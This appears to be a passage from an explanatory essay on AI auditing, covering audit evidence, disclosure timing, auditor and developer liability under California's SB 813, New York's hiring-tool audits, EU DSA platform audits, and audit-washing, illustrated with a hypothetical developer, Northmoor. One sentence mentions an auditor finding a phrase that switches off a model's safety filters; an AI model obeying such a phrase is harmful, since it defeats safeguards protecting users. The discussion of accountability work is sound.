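*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviews a much wider range of work, covering 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and audits by selected newsrooms, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies and government bodies. It counts any independent assessment meant to hold someone accountable as an audit, so many of its examples had no formal criteria or audit report. The consequences of these audits varied greatly.

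- **Journalists** had the strongest record. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup prompted regulators and legislators to act. One result was a settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using an audience-targeting tool for housing advertisements.
- **Campaign groups** often got results through the courts. The American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against cuts that an algorithm had made to the benefits of people with developmental disabilities in Idaho.
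- **Regulators** could impose penalties themselves. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.
- **Academics** sometimes brought about changes, such as the withdrawal of a widely used image dataset, but the effects of their work were often unclear.
- **Consultancies** that companies had hired left little public trace of what changed afterwards.

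HireVue is a partial exception to the last point. After ORCAA audited HireVue, the company said it would change its practices and stop using facial analysis. But a privacy group had already complained formally to the Federal Trade Commission, and that complaint may have mattered more than the audit. HireVue had commissioned the audit and set its scope, and people had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the results.

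Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit's aims, target and communication mattered more than its timing or whether the auditor had a contract with the company. Specific audits had more effect. At Northmoor, managers would find it hard to evade "make the release tool reject unsigned changes by 1 March", but they could claim to have satisfied "strengthen release governance" by holding a meeting.

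The comparison is probably unfair to consultancies. The review covered prominent newsrooms and campaign groups, whose successes are easy to find, but one of the law firms it studied markets its work as "privileged and confidential". Such a firm could have persuaded its clients to correct many faults without outsiders knowing. The review can therefore show which audits had visible consequences, but not which corrected the most faults.

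*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) reads the same review more optimistically, saying that audits outside academia often lead to significant sanctions and changes. Birhane and colleagues themselves call such effects "fairly uncommon" across AI auditing. Both statements can be true if the well-known cases are the exceptions.

Both works also warn about audit-washing, in which a company uses an audit to look accountable without being so. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a campaign group's testing method. The claim did not address legal and ethical objections to how the company had collected its photographs. Northmoor could do something similar by announcing that it had "completed an independent audit" without mentioning the late signatures.

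### When should findings become public?

The main argument for publishing audit findings is that it lets customers respond to them. But publication can also help attackers, and staff may tell an auditor less if they expect to be quoted publicly. Where audits are voluntary, a company that fears publicity can hire a less thorough auditor or none at all.

How soon to publish a finding depends on whether someone could use it to cause harm. Northmoor could disclose the late signatures immediately, because nobody can use that information to attack a hospital. But if the auditor discovers a phrase that switches off the model's safety filters, the details should stay secret while engineers fix the problem.

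When auditors report a fault privately, the secrecy needs a time limit. Gender Shades followed a procedure from computer security, in which researchers report a flaw privately, give the company time to respond and then publish. The companies had 52 days between getting the results and being named in the press. IBM released its new version two weeks after the press coverage, while Microsoft and Face++ took about four months longer. If the researchers had promised to wait until every company finished its repair, any of them could have put off the bad publicity by delaying the work.

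Even when the details must stay secret, Northmoor could publish how many findings remain open, how serious they are and how long each is overdue. A hospital would then know that Northmoor had ignored a serious problem for 14 months, and an attacker would gain very little.

Anthropic has proposed fairly strong publication rights for evaluators. According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for federal-style regulation would have evaluators keep secrets such as a model's architecture, but would generally let them publish anything else, including complaints about how the developer behaved during the review. OpenAI's terms with some of its embedded assessors are much more restrictive.

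### Who answers when an audited system causes harm?

Suppose an attacker uses Northmoor's model to shut down the hospital's network a month after a favourable audit. Northmoor is still accountable for its own actions. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explains that, under the state's general rule, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Northmoor set the threshold for its hazard tests, released the model and could have withdrawn it. Those decisions remained Northmoor's even though it had hired an auditor.

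An audit could even weaken Northmoor's position in court. If the auditor had warned about unsigned releases and the company had done nothing for a year, the hospital's lawyers could use the warning to argue that Northmoor knew about the danger. This risk gives companies a reason to correct faults quickly, but also a reason to avoid looking for them or to use legal privilege to keep the findings confidential.

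The auditor should answer for the quality of the audit, not for everything the model does. An auditor who reports that every signature was on time without opening the files is careless, but one who draws a proper sample can still miss the only dangerous change through bad luck. Northmoor could sue a careless auditor for breach of contract. The hospital didn't hire the auditor, so its right to sue would depend on the law where it brought the case, and often on whether the auditor knew the hospital would rely on the report.

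Regulators can also discipline auditors, as financial regulators do by fining them or barring them from the industry. Under California's SB 813, officials deciding whether to suspend or remove a designated auditor will have to consider misleading reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity, among other things. The Assembly committee reports that the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups wanted AI auditors to face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence. This is a reasonable request, although the groups made it while opposing the bill that created the state's registry of auditors.

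Too much liability would leave nobody willing to audit. Suppose an auditor charges Northmoor $1 million and has to pay for any catastrophe that follows a favourable report, even if the audit was careful. With a 1 in 500 chance of a $1 billion catastrophe, the auditor's expected bill is $2 million, twice the fee. Making auditors liable only for careless work, perhaps up to a fixed limit, would give them a reason to be thorough without driving away the competent ones.

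Auditors may also need protection from the companies they examine, especially when they work without a contract. Raji and colleagues describe how Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying its advertising, and how Instagram threatened legal action against the German group AlgorithmWatch. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, or conditional legal protections, for auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow established practice. They add that these protections shouldn't leave an injured person with nobody to hold responsible.

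### Should passing an audit protect the developer in court?

Some people want a safe harbour for the developer as well. SB 813 began as an attempt to create one, and legislators weakened it twice.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | If a private body had certified the model, the defendant had a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
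| May 2025 | The court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless there was evidence to the contrary |
| Signed in September 2026 | An audit that meets a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

Under the first version, the hospital would have lost its case even if it proved that Northmoor was careless. The Senate committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems with a certified self-driving system and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not have sued that company or the developer. The private body that certified the system would have risked only its authority to issue more certificates.

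The presumption in the second version, which CalMatters' digests describe, was weaker than it sounds, because someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway, and contrary evidence could overcome the presumption. It might still have discouraged some people from suing or led them to settle for less.

The final text on GovBuddy leaves the court to decide how much weight to give an audit. A judge could consider which version of the model the auditor examined and whether Northmoor had corrected the faults. The law doesn't make anyone liable merely for not following a standard identified under it.

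Legal protection would give companies a strong reason to take part in a voluntary scheme. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the original bill because they thought it would encourage AI companies to meet up-to-date safety requirements, and because independent experts could revise those requirements faster than a government agency. Developers would also know in advance what they had to do to avoid being sued.

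The Senate committee thought the original bill would do more harm than good. A developer with a certificate would have little financial reason to look for new dangers, and companies using its model might avoid investigating problems in case their knowledge made later harm look intentional. Certifiers would compete for customers, which could push them to lower their standards. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier. Lawyers for consumers added that courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards, so a developer doesn't need immunity to benefit from a good audit.

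The effect of legal protection on safety depends on whether auditors require more precautions than companies would already take to avoid lawsuits. Suppose better monitoring would cost Northmoor $2 million and prevent $10 million of expected harm. If injured people could recover all of their losses, Northmoor would save money by installing it. If a certificate blocked their claims and the auditor didn't require the monitoring, Northmoor would have no financial reason to install it.

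But lawsuits often recover much less than the full harm, because victims may be unable to prove what caused it or the company may run out of money. If Northmoor expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm, or $1 million, it wouldn't spend $2 million on monitoring even without a safe harbour. An auditor who insisted on the monitoring would then prevent more harm than the lawsuits would, and some legal protection might be justified to get Northmoor to participate.

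Today's AI audits can't justify much legal protection, because auditors have no agreed standard for what is safe enough. California's final wording therefore seems about right. It gives a careful company useful evidence to show a judge, but it doesn't let a weak audit alone defeat an injured person's claim.

If legislators later offer stronger protection, they should limit it to the risks and model versions that the auditor examined, and end it when a company fails to correct a serious finding. Northmoor would then lose its protection on the day it missed the deadline for fixing the release tool.

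## Do outside audits strengthen internal accountability or take its place?

An outside audit can strengthen the internal controls it examines or weaken them. An auditor who reports Northmoor's late signatures gives its board something to act on. But the safety officer may read test results less carefully, knowing that an auditor will look at them later, and directors may stop asking questions once they have a favourable report.

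Outside audits and internal governance can be both complements and substitutes, because finding a fault and correcting it are different jobs. They are complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable, as with a printer and ink, and substitutes when it makes the other less valuable, as with butter and margarine.

### A small model

Suppose Northmoor's staff find a given fault with probability d₁ and the auditor finds it with probability d₂. If either finds it, someone at Northmoor corrects it with probability r. If their misses are independent, the chance that the fault gets fixed is

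[1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)] × r

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them finds the fault. If staff find half of all faults (d₁ = 0.5) and the auditor finds 60% (d₂ = 0.6), together they find 80%. The table shows how many faults get fixed at a company that corrects nearly everything it learns about and at one that corrects little.

| | Corrects 90% of known faults | Corrects 20% of known faults |
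|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 45% fixed | 10% fixed |
| Staff and auditor | 72% fixed | 16% fixed |
| Added by the audit | 27 points | 6 points |

The auditor does the same work at both companies, but that work is four and a half times as valuable at the company that acts on the findings.

The audit raises the share of faults fixed by (1 − d₁) × d₂ × r, where d₁ is the share of faults that staff find, d₂ is the share of the remaining faults that the auditor finds, and r is the share of known faults that the company corrects. Staff and auditor are substitutes in finding faults. If Northmoor's staff improved until they found 90% of faults, the audit would add only about 5 percentage points, even with r at 0.9. Auditing and the will to correct faults are complements, because a higher r always makes the audit more valuable. At the company that corrects only 20% of known faults, an auditor who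 found every fault would get 20% of them fixed, while keeping the ordinary auditor and raising r to 0.5 would get 40% fixed.

The formula treats d₁ and r as fixed, but most of the disagreement about audits is over whether they change these values. If the report goes to a board that sets deadlines, r might rise from 0.2 to 0.5, and the audit would then add 30 points instead of 6. If r starts at 0.9 and managers relax after a decent report, the audit does net harm once r falls below about 0.56. The benefit would shrink further if the auditor tends to miss the same problems as staff.

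### Evidence from accounting

Listed companies have had both internal and external auditors for decades, and the external audit fee roughly indicates how much work the external auditors do. Felix, Gramling and Maletta surveyed the internal and external auditors of 70 large American companies for *The Contribution of Internal Audit as a Determinant of External Audit Fees* (2001). They found that the fee was lower when internal auditors contributed more to the external audit, as one would expect if internal and external audit work were substitutes.

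In *Relation between External Audit Fees, Audit Committee Characteristics and Internal Audit* (2006), Goodwin-Stewart and Kent found that listed Australian companies which made more use of internal audit paid their external auditors more.

These results are compatible. Within one audit, an hour of good internal audit work can save the external auditor an hour. Across companies, a board that worries about its controls may buy more internal and external auditing, and a large, complicated company may need more of both. But fees measure effort, so neither study can show how many faults anyone corrected.

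Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act requires managers of listed companies to assess their own controls over financial reporting every year. Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to give an opinion on those controls too. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted smaller companies from 404(b), broadly those with less than $75 million of shares in public hands. As a result, some companies have an outsider checking their controls, while others rely mostly on their managers' assessments.

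Bedard and Graham used audit firms' own records for *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies* (2011). Auditors had detected about three-quarters of the weaknesses that companies hadn't yet corrected, even though managers had a legal duty to look for them. Companies also tended to rate weaknesses as less serious than their auditors did. These results don't mean that staff found only a quarter of all weaknesses, because the count leaves out those they found and fixed early.

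The benefits of outside audits seem to depend on whether companies fix the weaknesses in their internal controls. *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation on Accrual Quality* (Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues, 2008) studied accruals, the parts of reported profit that rest on estimates rather than cash. Companies whose auditors confirmed that they had fixed a weakness later reported more reliable accruals than companies that hadn't fixed theirs.

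*Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that exempt companies saved about $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014 but lost about $719 million in earnings because they didn't fix weak controls. It also estimates that a fall of about $935 million in their market value was delayed because investors didn't know about the weaknesses. The last two figures depend on a statistical prediction of which companies had unreported weaknesses, so they are much less certain than the fee savings.

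Some evidence favours the exemption. In *Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?* (2011), Kinney and Shepardson compared small companies that got their first audit of controls with slightly smaller ones whose managers had to report on controls for the first time, but without that audit. Disclosure of serious weaknesses rose to similar levels in both groups, and the companies without the extra audit paid far less. Managers' reports can apparently achieve much of what the audit does. But every one of these companies still had an outside auditor for its accounts, who might well notice a false report about controls. An AI developer that assesses itself usually has no outsider in a position to do the same.

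### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Employers must publish the results and tell applicants that they use such a tool.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each, to see what job seekers could find. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

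The law covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its own hiring process. When an employer has published no audit, nobody can tell whether it has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

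Auditors calculate an "impact ratio" by dividing one group's success rate by that of the most successful group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios that the students found were below 0.8, but employers with bad results may have kept them private. The theoretical maximum penalty under the law is $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit that used a published audit as evidence might cost far more.

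Missing data can also hide a low ratio. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. They found that many tools' ratios could fall below 0.8, depending on the race or sex of applicants for whom it wasn't recorded. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, for a ratio of 0.8. Another 40 applicants don't state their sex, and none of them advance. If all 40 are women, the true ratio is 0.57.

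Even when an audit accurately finds severe bias, Local Law 144 only requires the employer to publish the result. The law sets no maximum for bias and gives no guidance on repairing a biased tool, so the employer decides how much to fix, if anything. Other discrimination laws still apply, but the federal agency that enforces them would usually need a complaint before investigating.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of that enforcement. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the department had found one. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised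 the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews. The department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

Local Law 144 is therefore weak evidence about audits in general, and better evidence about a law that lets employers decide whether they need an audit, doesn't collect the results centrally and doesn't require anyone to act on them. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York, so the law did change at least one employer's conduct without an audit.

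### Audits of large online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a better test because companies can't opt out. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must have an independent audit every year. The audit covers duties such as assessing the risks their services create, protecting children and explaining how they recommend content. The platform itself commissions and pays for the audit (Zornetta, 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*).

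Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), when an auditor recommends a change, the company must publish a report explaining how it will make the change or why it won't. Readers can therefore see which findings the company says led to corrections.

Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) is an encouraging example. The accounting firm EY checked 352 obligations across five Google services and found that Google had failed to meet 21. Google reports that it has already corrected 18 of these failures. It corrected 11 during the audit, including nine that dated from the first year's audit, and EY checked all 11 corrections. The other seven will not be independently checked until the next audit.

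X, formerly Twitter, did almost the reverse. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, found basic gaps in X's assessment of the risks from its recommender systems, moderation and advertising. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these points, partly because the European Commission was already investigating it and might reach different conclusions. X then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no opinion on the matters under investigation. BDO belongs to an industry group whose guidance discourages auditors from giving such opinions.

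The difference between Google and X may reflect the faults their audits found as well as how seriously each company takes audits. One of Google's faults was that YouTube hadn't published 24 of its 33 sets of terms in all 24 official EU languages. Translating terms is cheap and nobody at YouTube has much reason to resist it, whereas reconsidering how a platform recommends posts could affect its revenue. A company's r is probably high for cheap corrections and much lower for expensive ones, so an audit that mostly finds faults that are cheap to fix will look more effective than it is.

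For two years, Pornhub has resisted the costly step of checking every visitor's age, arguing that it would create privacy risks and drive people to less safe sites (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and failed the company on the protection of minors for the second year running. The auditor can repeat the finding every year, but only the Commission can impose a fine.

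#### Are the platforms improving?

Across all the platforms, the share of obligations with a negative opinion fell from 11% in the first round of audits to 6% in the second, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The count comes from KPMG, which audits some of the platforms.

Part of the fall in negative opinions may be genuine, since Google's corrections would contribute to it. But an auditor who withholds an opinion doesn't record a negative one, so X's change of auditor could have reduced the count even if X itself did nothing differently. KPMG notes that Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion in the second round because so many of their obligations were under investigation. The second round also included four platforms that hadn't published an audit before.

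Better compliance also does not necessarily mean lower risk. EPD's *The Digital Services Act*, an analysis by two civil society groups, compared the platforms' first and second sets of risk reports and found no meaningful change in how the platforms dealt with threats to elections and public debate. Companies may have been fixing what auditors could check most easily.

Audit quality varied. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared how the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok assessed the same legal duties. TikTok's auditor, KPMG, admitted that it couldn't get enough evidence to tell whether users' choices had properly changed their recommendations throughout the year, and gave a negative conclusion. YouTube's auditor, EY, reported that the platform distinguished children from adults "with reasonable accuracy" and gave a positive conclusion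 without publishing an accuracy figure. In its Facebook audit, EY accepted the age that users typed in.

The auditors may have done more than the public versions of their reports show. Still, Solarova and colleagues identify a worrying pattern. Auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence reached negative conclusions, while vaguer claims passed. A platform that noticed this would have good reason to prefer a less candid auditor.

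ChatGPT will soon go through the same process. The Commission designated it a very large search engine under the DSA on 31 August 2026 and gave OpenAI four months to comply, according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The yearly audit will cover OpenAI's duties under the DSA, such as managing risks to users, but not how OpenAI controls its unreleased models.

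### Managing for the audit

The best-known account of how audits can go wrong is *The Audit Society* (1997) by Michael Power, a professor of accounting. Auditors can't observe most of what an organisation does, so they check its internal controls. The organisation then has to produce records that an auditor can check, and over time it may put more effort into the records than into the work.

Power describes two ways this can happen. An organisation can "decouple" the audit from its work by setting up a department to satisfy the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. At Northmoor, this would mean a compliance team that tidies the sign-off forms every December. The audit can also "colonise" the work, so that staff come to judge themselves by whatever the auditors measure. A safety officer at Northmoor would then believe that a model is safe because its form has been signed.

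The DSA audits show signs of both. Albert found that in the first round, auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process for assessing risks. Platforms must also assess the risks of an important new feature before they launch it. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this assessment, rather than judging whether a particular launch had needed one. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that platforms also defined some of their own benchmarks for compliance. A platform could respond to these audits by improving its policies while still launching the same features.

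An outside audit can shift responsibility as well as effort. Once Northmoor has a favourable report, its head of product can answer a worried engineer by pointing to the auditor, and the hospital may skip its own tests. But the auditor checked 200 forms against a company rule and never agreed to be responsible for the model's safety. If something goes wrong, each of them can say that they relied on somebody else. Bovens describes this as the problem of "many hands", and the audit adds another party to it.

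A harsher version of the complaint is audit-washing, or using an audit to look accountable. Goodman and Trehu, in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), argue that AI audits are especially prone to it while there is no agreement on who should do them, what they should cover and what standard they should use. Gerchick and colleagues list it among the concerns about New York's hiring audits. News outlets initially described the law requiring those audits as making companies prove that their software wasn't racist or sexist, which a table of impact ratios can't do.

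Unlike audit-washing, which requires someone to exaggerate, displacement can occur even if everyone is honest. Whether it does harm depends heavily on how good the audit is. Suppose Northmoor's staff find half of all faults, and that r stays the same. If an auditor finds 60%, the company will find more faults than before even if its staff stop looking. If the auditor finds only 20%, the company will find fewer than before once its staff's own rate falls below 37.5%. A superficial audit that makes staff slightly complacent can therefore be worse than no audit.

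This calculation overstates the value of a good auditor because it ignores time. Staff can find a fault on the day they create it, while an annual audit may find it 11 months later. That delay may not matter much for a fault in an accounting record, but for a fault in a model that can help shut down a hospital's network, it could matter more than anything in the formula.

Nobody has measured how often AI auditing displaces internal work in this way. The studies of Local Law 144 and the DSA rely mostly on published documents, which can't show whether someone inside a company started reading test results less carefully.

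### When scrutiny raises effort

People who expect an inspection may also work harder. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who anticipate an independent review may invest in stronger safeguards before a risk turns into a failure. They also point out that close-knit teams can talk themselves out of their doubts, which is harder when an outsider doesn't share the team's assumptions. If so, the audit would raise d₁ in the model as well as adding d₂.

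Evidence from AI gives some support to the view that outside audits strengthen internal accountability. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed, though this doesn't show that the developers tried harder because they expected to be tested. The Gujarat trial is stronger evidence of a response to scrutiny, since the worst polluters cut their emissions once a regulator was getting honest reports. The improvement among companies named in *Actionable Auditing* also suggests that companies respond to scrutiny.

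*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews psychological research on when having to explain oneself leads to better thinking. People think more carefully and self-critically when they know in advance that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know, and who cares about accuracy and about how they reached the decision. They tend to say what the audience wants to hear if they know what that is, and to defend a decision if they learn only after making it that they must explain it.

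This largely reconciles Power with the optimists. If Northmoor's auditor checks the dates on the forms every year, the safety officer will make sure the dates are perfect. But if the auditor might pick any of the 2,000 changes and ask why the officer thought a score of 52 was safe, the officer has to think about that beforehand. Most of the research concerns individuals in experiments, so it may not fully apply to a company whose lawyers prepare staff for the auditor's questions.

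Criteria that are too vague cause a different problem, because staff don't know what standard to prepare for. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting children under the DSA. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their own procedures with these guidelines. They also found that Snapchat had added risks such as criminals recruiting children. An auditor can combine published criteria with unpredictable questions about how the company met them.

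Outside auditors can also help a company's own staff improve. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors who work with several developers can spot patterns and pass on safeguards that work. If Northmoor's auditor has seen a better cyberattack test elsewhere and is free to describe it, Northmoor's staff could run it themselves on every change. The auditor would have less to find the next year, and the public would be better off.

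### What is the right mix?

BSA, a trade group for software companies, recommends in *Enhancing AI Accountability* that companies assess the impact of high-risk systems themselves and that lawmakers not require outside audits until there are agreed international standards. Internal assessments keep secrets inside the company, cost less and use people who already understand the product. Regulators can also ask to see them during an investigation. BSA's members would bear the cost of compulsory audits, which gives it a reason to be cautious about them.

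The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommends both internal and independent evaluations in *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), and suggests that independent evaluation may be necessary for the riskiest systems. The companion page, *Independent Evaluations* (2024), accepts that internal evaluations are currently more mature, and observes that their effect depends on how the company communicates the results and how much management cares about them. NTIA also thinks an auditor should check whether the company has a reviewer with enough power who wasn't directly involved in building the system.

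Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to have outside audits, because otherwise the careful developers would pay for them while the riskiest ones skipped them. They also worry that audits could become a formality.

On all three views, companies should assess themselves and today's auditing standards are inadequate. The main disagreement is whether to wait for better standards.

BSA is right that a compulsory audit without standards may be poor, and the first DSA audits support this. But waiting for standards can delay them, because auditors and regulators learn what a standard should contain partly by trying to apply a vague one, and companies have little reason to help write standards that would trigger a new obligation. BSA's alternative also depends on regulators being able to tell a good internal assessment from a bad one, yet New York's regulator looked at 32 companies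 and missed most of the potential problems that a second reviewer found.

BSA also argues that if companies had to publish their internal assessments, staff would look less thoroughly and write down fewer problems. NTIA takes this argument seriously. This is another example of displacement, and it is a good reason to treat internal assessments and outside audits differently. Northmoor's engineers should be able to write "I think this test is useless" in an internal review without seeing it published. The outside auditor should be able to read that review, check whether anyone responded and publish a conclusion.

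A more thorough audit is a poor place to start when a developer ignores what it already knows. The DSA's requirement to answer each recommendation publicly takes little effort, and lawmakers could add it to an audit law without waiting for better standards. The requirement didn't force X to change how it assesses risks, and it wouldn't force Northmoor to repair its release tool, but Northmoor would have to put its refusal in writing, where the hospital and the state could read it.
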